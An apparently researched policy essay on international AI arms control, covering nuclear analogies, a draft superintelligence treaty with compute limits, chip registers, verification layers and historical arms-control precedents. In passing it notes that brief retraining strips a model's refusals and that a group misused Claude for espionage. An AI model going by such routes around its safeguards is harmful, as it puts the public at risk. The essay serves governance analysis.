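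These claims are sensible, but the review can't show that nuclear history is more instructive than the history of aviation or medicine. Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so nearly all the writers had already decided the comparison was worth making. She also reports how they used it but doesn't test whether their lessons were correct. A proposal does not become more workable because governments once discussed a similar one. The analogy is most reliable as a source of warnings, because a method that was barely workable for plutonium will probably be harder to apply to software that anyone can copy.

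An AI Frontiers article argues that the nuclear analogy is harmful. It describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an ingredient nobody else can get. According to the article, AI has no such ingredient and "is not a weapon at all". It argues instead for bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

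The cartel argument is strong against any plan to stop AI from spreading around the world. It is much weaker against an agreement among the few countries that can train the largest models, because the agreement would limit what those countries do, not what others can buy. Safety standards are also better at preventing accidents than attacks. An airline wants its aircraft to land safely, but someone who retrains a model to help with break-ins has no reason to follow the standard.

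Klyman and Piliero, like Vaynman and Volpe, would focus on rules for behaviour. They point to the American and Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. A similar agreement might require countries to warn each other of AI accidents or large training runs. Their other example, a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets through hacking, is less encouraging, since an American official accused China in 2018 of breaking it.

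They also want rivals to share safety technology, as the United States did with the Soviet Union over electronic locks for nuclear weapons. Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, found that such sharing requires more trust as the technology becomes more complex, because explaining it reveals more about the weapon. A lock that prevents unauthorised use may be simple enough to describe to a rival, but methods for controlling a large AI model may not be.

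*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting American policy. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme to race for advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026 objected that this comparison hides the government's much smaller role, since companies now build the technology. Yet Gibbons sees a useful parallel between an American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone and an AI company head's power to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She considers both a dangerous concentration of responsibility.

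Participants at the same meeting doubted that anyone could build a full equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI, and favoured narrow agreements that could grow over time. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. However, a government may refuse to restrain its own companies while it fears that a rival will not do the same. Still, the American government could promise in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because it ran the tests. It could not make a similar promise about large training runs unless it had the legal power to stop a company from starting one.

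## Counting and monitoring AI chips

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium and enriched uranium, so inspectors could track them under a treaty much as they track those materials under nuclear safeguards. They could count the chips without first deciding which AI models are weapons.

### The case from nuclear history

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is an early and detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification. Baker, who did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, imagines chips with a built-in activity log that an owner could not alter without leaving traces. States would declare where their chips are, and inspectors would visit to check the chips and their logs.

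Governments would probably object to the loss of secrecy, the cost and the lack of legal precedent. Baker answers each objection by pointing to what states accepted for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, the inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

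Nuclear safeguards have worked well at declared sites but poorly at detecting hidden ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to ones they visited, and outsiders learned how close Iraq had come to building a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. An accurate count of declared chips would likewise not reveal a hidden data centre.

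Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing ways to check chips without exposing models or data, and on governments setting up a limited scheme that they can later extend. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments at the time would have rejected the short-notice inspections that are now an important part of its work.

### A draft treaty with numbers

The most detailed scheme so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, rather than to control weapons. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think such a system could wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead their draft treaty, and a technical body would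 do the daily work. The researchers describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² operations | Needs a report, approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
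| Holding chips in one cluster | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limit on clusters would still affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The scheme starts with a register of every cluster above the limit. Within 120 days, each member would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its clusters, then update the list every 90 days. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed their destruction. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This would be easier because a single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

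Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units, so a careful count has no measurement error. But just eighty hidden chips could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in a year. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum, or about 1.3 × 10²² in a year. Chipmakers have already sold millions of AI chips, many of them before anyone considered a register.

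The registered clusters would have to be in declared data centres that inspectors could reach quickly. Companies could keep their large sites, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely.

Before a training run of more than 10²² operations, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also demand copies of the model, including the finished version, and the draft requires it to share everything it receives with the United States and China, so each country could obtain the other's new models. The two countries might tolerate this for models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, but they would find it very hard to accept under a treaty that allowed larger ones.

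Inspectors would then check how the chips were being used. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A member that suspected another country of cheating could request an inspection, and that country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the request being approved. Penalties for a violation could include closer monitoring, surrender of chips and sanctions. The draft also allows "protective actions", which could extend to a pre-emptive attack in self-defence.

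The treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a penalty against itself. The treaty would therefore be weakest against the countries that matter most, though they could still use their intelligence agencies to monitor each other.

An open violation could also be very fast. A data centre with 100,000 chips could in theory complete 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. It would be hard to use that many chips efficiently on so small a run, but even at a tenth of the speed it would finish in under three days. Continuous monitoring might detect the run in time, but an inspection on 24 hours' notice might not. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but decided the benefits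 of using them under supervision were too great to give up.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The hardest step is establishing how a known chip is being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six verification methods, called layers. The proposal covers only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
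|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of each chip's work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signs | More activity than the owner declared | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
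| Whistleblowers | Violations known to staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together could catch violations that one missed. If each of the six layers had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time. But if the chips were older models at a hidden site with no monitoring devices, only the three layers that rely on people would still work, and they would miss the violation about 22 per cent of the time. The layers may also not be independent, since a government that frightened its staff into silence would weaken both whistleblowing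 and interviews.

The methods that rely on people are available now, but most of the technical ones are not. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around them until engineers have done much more work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and similarly found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature.

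Simpler tools exist, but they were made for cooperative customers. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A power meter alone cannot distinguish training a model from simulating the climate. False alarms would also be a problem, because if the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless jobs, a site that ran 10,000 of them would produce 500 such alarms.

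A meter inside the chip would give better evidence. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance of authorised work. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that these devices need not be unbreakable, as long as breaking them leaves evidence. The seals on nuclear equipment work the same way.

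### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

The number of chips needed for a training run follows from a simple sum:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

A run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times larger than the draft treaty allows. Finishing it in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would take about 29,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips alone would draw roughly 20 megawatts, so the site would be hard to hide.

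But developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The table shows how many chips it would take to produce the same model in 100 days at each rate.

| Years later | Chips needed at sixfold a year | Chips needed at threefold a year |
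|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 130 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 22 | 360 |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. At the sixfold rate, a run that is easy to spot today would be in the uncertain range within two years. On the shortest estimate, meters would take five and a half years to become widespread. By then, the same run would need about 70 ordinary chips at the slower rate and one or two at the faster. Either trend may not last that long, but a treaty that relied on future meters would depend on both slowing.

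Fixed compute thresholds already miss important models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Outsiders who misjudge the training compute of publicly sold models are unlikely to estimate it more accurately for secret ones.

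The European Union's AI law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Ansari notes a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which would have excluded most of the 2026 Claude models. Lowering a threshold every year would keep it relevant, but it would also cover more universities and small companies.

Scher and colleagues would instead slow the trend by restricting research that makes training more efficient. Otherwise, they warn, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Their warning is close to the argument against arms control for AI, which concludes that a treaty must either fail or cover ordinary computing.

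Chip monitoring would not be enough to enforce such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100s. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to confirm the best of them. To detect the smaller experiments, inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informers and code reviews. AI systems that do research would make enforcement harder, because they are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

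### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The agreement Daley considers, on declaring large training runs, is milder because both countries would continue to develop AI. It could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected a lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn the other by declaring its runs.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make a deal less likely even when both sides want one. The tools that detect a banned run can also extract secrets from harmless data. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power records, the reports could show when its next model is due. A government would also have to consider what a rival's future AI might learn from data the rival had stored years earlier.

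Monitoring also requires a judgment about how much doubt is acceptable, which measurements alone cannot settle. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. The science ruled out some answers but left room for reasonable disagreement.

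Daley sees a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. More powerful AI tools speed up the loop because they can extract more information from every piece of data.

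His first remedy is the "filterability" described earlier, which would separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. He also wants independent teams to use assumptions that both sides agreed on in advance to test claims that a state could cheat. A trusted panel would keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. This would prevent opponents of a treaty from presenting every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless.

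Daley would start joint technical tests before negotiators settled their positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades, and AI would need much shorter cycles. The two sides should also agree on penalties in advance and monitor training runs while they are in progress, because it is too late to discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

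Nuclear experience gives some reason to think that inspections can also build trust. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA history that reported no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. States also accepted more intrusive inspections as they gained experience of milder ones. But the IAEA is an intermediary between the inspected state and its rivals. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would see everything the technical body learned, so they would have much more reason to fear spying.

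### Limiting capability instead of compute

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, companies could limit something closer to capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also leaders of OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

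Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability, p, to the piece that actually comes next. Then

loss = −average of ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. Companies would agree not to go below a given score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

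This limit would not loosen as training became more efficient, because it applies to the model's score, not to the compute used in training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post making this point by a commentator from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. A company could also check the score during training and stop as it approached the limit.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to this one. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it describes the model after its first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code, so two models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure,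 and that limiting perplexity would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is serious for weapons because skill at tasks like breaking into computers can improve a great deal in the later stage. Scores would also be hard to use in a treaty between states. They are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and developers keep it out of their training data, and a foreign inspector would need access to the model to confirm its score. Inspectors can, by contrast, estimate compute from chips and electricity without seeing the model. A workable agreement might use compute to decide which runs deserve attention and a range of capability tests to decide what happens next.

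### Weapons that chip monitoring would miss

Chip monitoring is best suited to detecting the training of a future model, more capable than any that exists, in a large data centre. It could give other states weeks or months of warning, far more than they would get before a software update to a drone fleet.

Monitoring chips can do much less about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than their limit of 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. Their limit of 10²³ operations on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to such models. But removing a model's refusals takes only brief retraining, which uses a tiny fraction of that limit and would fall below even the threshold for monitoring.

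Attackers may not need to train a model. The group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 only ran the model, and so did the researchers who found weaknesses in cryptography. An inspector who checked only whether chips were training new models would have found nothing wrong in either case. Monitoring could still limit the scale of such work, because running many thousands of copies of a large model at once requires a large data centre. To go further, inspectors would have to examine what people ask the models to do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps unreliable.

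Small devices are even further outside the scope of a chip treaty. The computer in the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is far below the 16-chip limit, and developers can usually train image-recognition software for such a device with much less than 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues give image recognition as an example of obviously safe software that their treaty should not cover.

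Read literally, though, their draft might cover a depot full of these drones, because it counts AI chips held in one place and sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Together, 161 drones with 8 gigabytes each would exceed that limit. This is presumably unintended. Even if an army registered the depot, the entry would list the processors but not whether the drones wait for a human to approve their targets.

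## The comparison with conventional, chemical and biological arms control

Arms control negotiators were already dealing with machines that could be converted to another use in the 1920s, when they worried that merchant ships might become cruisers and airliners might become bombers. Some arms control treaties limit objects by features an outsider can see or measure, such as a ship's guns. Others ban a purpose and leave the same object legal for every other use.

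### Ships, tanks and bombers

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies. The treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped each country's total battleship tonnage, allowing 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. For most smaller warships, the limits were 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

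The drafters also tried to prevent conversions. In peacetime, signatories could not prepare merchant ships to carry weapons, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. They had to remove the guns, ammunition and aiming instruments from any warship due for scrapping, along with either its engines or its side armour, so that they could not easily return it to service.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on submarines. It also required every country to weigh ships the same way, without fuel or ballast water (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Foreign observers could count ships and judge the size of their guns, but for weight they relied largely on the owning country's figures, and Japan and Italy built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit.

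Japan also designed ships for breakout. Its Mogami-class cruisers, which counted as light cruisers under the London treaty, carried 6.1-inch guns that Japan replaced with 8-inch ones after leaving the treaties. It also converted submarine support ships into aircraft carriers, as their designers had intended. Even so, each conversion took months in the shipyard.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took the same approach on land and added inspectors. It allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also capped their other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The definitions relied on measurements, such as a tank weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Some ambulances and command vehicles had the same hull as a troop carrier, so the treaty put these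 "look-alikes" in a separate category that was exempt from the caps but open to inspection.

Members destroyed more than 50,000 weapons under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. But before signing it, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands more east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

Aircraft were harder to classify, because bombers, tankers and patrol planes can share an airframe. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in the second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, signed in 1979. The treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *SALT II* (1979) counted every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay might qualify, but cosmetic changes such as new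 paint would not. The differences also had to be visible to satellites and other remote monitoring. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tankers in this way within six months of the treaty taking effect.

A similar presumption applied to pilotless aircraft. If either side had tested or deployed one to deliver a weapon, every aircraft of that type counted as a weapon. An unarmed aircraft was exempt from the rules on cruise missiles only if it looked different from one.

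The two governments bargained when no visible difference would settle the matter. They exempted the Tu-142, a submarine-hunting version of a Soviet bomber. They disputed the range of another bomber, the Backfire, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979) to build no more than 30 a year. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

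### Civil aircraft that could become bombers

After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany were supposed to separate ordinary machinery from machinery meant for making weapons. They had about 7,000 factories to check, and many of the machines could serve either purpose. Vaynman and Volpe cite the arms maker Rheinmetall, which produced artillery under cover of railway work.

The closest precedent for AI, though, is the civil aeroplane. The Treaty of Versailles banned a German air force, and for a time the Allies also stopped Germany from building any aircraft. When they lifted that ban in May 1922, they replaced it with nine rules for telling civil aircraft from military ones. *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper summary from that July held in Papers Past, lists the main limits. An aircraft counted as military if it could climb above 4,000 metres, fly at 170 kilometres an hour at 2,000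 metres, carry more than 600 kilograms, or fly without a pilot. Germany also had to declare its aircraft factories, register its aircraft and pilots, and keep no more spare engines than civil flying needed.

*Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke 1981) describes how manufacturers had to submit each design to an Allied committee before building it. The rules also applied to existing aircraft. The Staaken E 4/20, an advanced all-metal airliner with four engines and room for 12 to 18 passengers, could fly at over 200 kilometres an hour, almost as fast as the best fighters of 1920. Its owners had to scrap it in November 1922.

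The director of the German manufacturers' association protested that there was not yet a sharp line between military and civil aircraft, and that the rules would stop experiments that could make flying safer (Papers Past). He had a commercial interest in this argument, but he was right about the technology. Greater speed, range and load improve airliners as well as bombers, so the Allies could not limit German bombers without also limiting German airliners.

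Germans evaded the controls, and a register of AI chips would have to withstand similar tactics. Even before the nine rules, firms cut the official stamps out of approved aircraft and attached them to better ones, put false serial numbers on engines, and hid spare parts behind false walls. By February 1922 the inspectors had counted 190 aircraft that firms had built or begun despite the ban. The German government also paid manufacturers to move production abroad. Junkers went to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, and Heinkel to Sweden.

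Technical progress also created pressure to change the limits. In 1924 Germany asked the Allies to relax them because aviation had advanced. The British foreign secretary told Parliament the following year that Allied experts had unanimously agreed to raise the speed limit to 180 kilometres an hour and the load limit to 900 kilograms (Hansard's *German aviation restrictions* (1925)). Limits on AI training would instead have to tighten over time, because training keeps becoming more efficient.

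The Allies agreed to drop the performance limits in May 1926, for political and commercial reasons. Germany had regained control of its airspace in 1923 and used it against its neighbours' airlines, confiscating 14 French aircraft that lacked permission to cross its territory, according to the U.S. State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*. Relations improved with the Locarno treaties of 1925, and France and Germany signed an air-traffic agreement on the same day that the Allies agreed to drop the limits. Germany still promised to have no air force and to limit how many of its soldiers and sailors held pilot's licences. In March 1935 the Nazi government announced that it had an air force, as the U.S. State Department's *Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* records. One of its early bombers, the Junkers Ju 52, began as a civil transport. Specialised bombers soon replaced it, so the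 factories and trained pilots probably mattered more than the converted airliners.

By then a much bolder plan had failed. At the League of Nations disarmament conference in 1932, France argued that limits on air forces would be useless without controls on civil aviation, because "the placing of weapons on a civil flying machine" was enough to make it military. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) describes a system in which international bodies would own every transport aircraft above a certain size and international companies would run the air routes. The League could requisition the aircraft, but individual states would promise not to. Countries could keep smaller civil aircraft. The memorandum left the size limit blank, and France conceded that a limit on weight might not be enough without another on engine power.

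In July 1932 the conference resolved to abolish bombing from the air, on condition that governments agreed on how to enforce the ban, including through controls on civil aircraft. De Madariaga (1932) told the delegates in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* that by October they had still not agreed on which weapons were offensive. In November the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". He spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control, but without much hope (*World police for world peace* (2009)).

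The objections resembled those now raised in AI policy. An industry federation warned that countries outside the scheme would take the lead in aviation (Hokitika Guardian (1932)). In February 1933 the American delegate said that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable (Papers Past's *Regulation of Aviation*). Germany walked out of the conference that October, and the plan failed.

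### A launcher that differed in its software

The dispute over American missile-defence sites in Europe is the nearest treaty precedent for a weapon whose function depends partly on software. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles at sea, and American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from a launcher called the Mk-41. The United States later installed the same type of launcher on land in Romania to fire interceptors at incoming missiles, and it planned another site in Poland. Russia argued that both sites broke the treaty because they could fire Tomahawks.

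American officials answered that the land-based launchers lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to fire Tomahawks. One conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser" (Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*). Shortening the launch tubes would not have kept Tomahawks out, because the interceptor is slightly longer than a Tomahawk.

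The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal (Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019)). The main American complaint was a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. On 18 August the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on land. The launcher appeared to be bolted to a trailer (Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*). President Putin called the American violation "evident and impossible to dispute", although the launcher in the test was configured differently from the one in Romania (Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*).

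The Federation of American Scientists considers Russia's legal case weak because the treaty covered a launcher only after it had fired a banned missile from land, and no Mk-41 had done so while the treaty was in force. But Russia had no way to check the American assurance about software. The test showed that the United States could adapt such a launcher quickly, though it did not prove that the site in Romania was ready to fire a Tomahawk.

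In 2020 Putin proposed that Russia inspect the European sites and the United States inspect Kaliningrad for the 9M729. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that Washington was willing to discuss transparency before it broke off talks because of the invasion of Ukraine. An inspection could have shown that cables and control cabinets were missing, which would have been useful because installing them takes time, but it could not have ruled out a later software change. It might not have satisfied Russia anyway, since Putin seemed to object mainly to missile defences in Europe as such.

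### Banning a purpose

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics, but in 1915 the German army released it at Ypres to choke soldiers in their trenches. No treaty could ban chlorine itself, so the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general-purpose criterion, which restricts chemicals by use rather than by name. As The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains, the convention bans toxic chemicals except for four kinds of purpose: peaceful work such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

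The "types and quantities" of a chemical must also fit its stated purpose. Suppose a city of a million people uses 300 litres of water per person a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It needs 600 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 220 tonnes a year. A month's supply at the waterworks would be normal, but 2,000 tonnes at an air base would be enough to treat the city's water for about nine years. An inspector could question that stockpile because of its size and location, without evidence of anyone's intent.

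The criterion also covers substances the drafters had never heard of. The nerve agent used to attack a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Members added its family of agents to the lists the following year.

The lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes the strictest one as covering chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose. The duties become lighter as civilian use grows:

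| Class | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | A country may hold no more than one tonne of all such chemicals, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants declare it above set amounts, and inspectors may visit |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | Plants declare it above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit |
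| Unlisted | Chlorine | No routine declaration, but use as a weapon is illegal |

Members also had to declare and destroy their stocks of chemical weapons. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says they could ask to convert weapons plants to peaceful production instead of demolishing them, at their own expense and under inspection. By 2023 members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection at short notice, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years. After a suspected attack, investigators can send samples to independent laboratories that must regularly pass accuracy tests.

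Chlorine shows the limits of this system. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that each government must control even unlisted chemicals where necessary. International inspectors, however, do not track ordinary stocks of them. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but its air force later dropped chlorine on towns. The attacks were plainly illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, but inspections did not prevent them. Investigators eventually established who was responsible.

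### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the same criterion to microbes and toxins. It bans types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. But it has no lists, required declarations or inspectorate.

Britain, which proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, thought at the time that verification was technically impossible. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a few cells can grow into a large stock within days, so counting stored stocks proves little. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which also made verification seem less urgent.

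The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged it in 1992.

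These revelations led to negotiations on adding inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 over the same trade-off between detection and disclosure, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating while exposing the secrets of biological defence programmes and drug companies. A civilian cover had hidden thousands of people and whole factories for more than 15 years, and a secret software programme would need far fewer people and no factories.

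### What an inspector could count in an AI weapon

For physical weapons, a treaty could limit several features without mentioning software:

| Feature | How an inspector could check it | What a cheat could do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of armed drones | Visit bases and count | Hide small drones in ordinary buildings |
| Size, range and warhead | Measure samples and watch tests | Use many small drones in place of a few large ones |
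| Processor and camera | Open randomly chosen drones | Store better parts elsewhere |
| Control stations and operators | Compare their number with the number of drones | Replace operators with software on the ground |
| Human approval before an attack | Read and test the software | Install another version later |

A cap on numbers would be the most useful of these, because it would apply whether or not the drones were autonomous. The earlier casualty estimate assumed that a quarter of the drones arrive and one person dies for every two arrivals. On those assumptions, a country limited to 50,000 small armed drones could kill about 6,000 people in one attack, well below the catastrophic threshold. But small drones are easier to hide than tanks, which weigh many tonnes. On Choussat's estimate, one shipping container could hold about 82,700 small drones, so a single hidden container could more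 than double a country's permitted force. Caps would work better for larger drones that need vehicles, launchers or runways.

Negotiators could also borrow the presumption from 1979 and count every drone of a model as autonomous once one of them had attacked without human approval. This would remove the need to check each drone's software. It would also give armies a reason to keep autonomy out of their most common models, since one test would bring the whole fleet under the limits. But an army can test targeting software in a simulator, where outsiders can't observe it from a distance as they can a missile test. The rule would also cause disputes over common models. Russia has argued that, under the rules of the lapsed missile treaty, one long-range test from the widely used American HIMARS rocket launcher would have made every HIMARS illegal.

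A drone could be exempt from the presumption if it had an observable difference that ruled out autonomy. One candidate is a drone that has no onboard processor capable of recognising targets and depends on an operator at the other end of a cable. This would be weaker evidence than a bomber's lack of a bomb bay, because a computer on the ground could take over from the operator without any visible change to the drone or the cable.

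### How a ban on purposes would read for software

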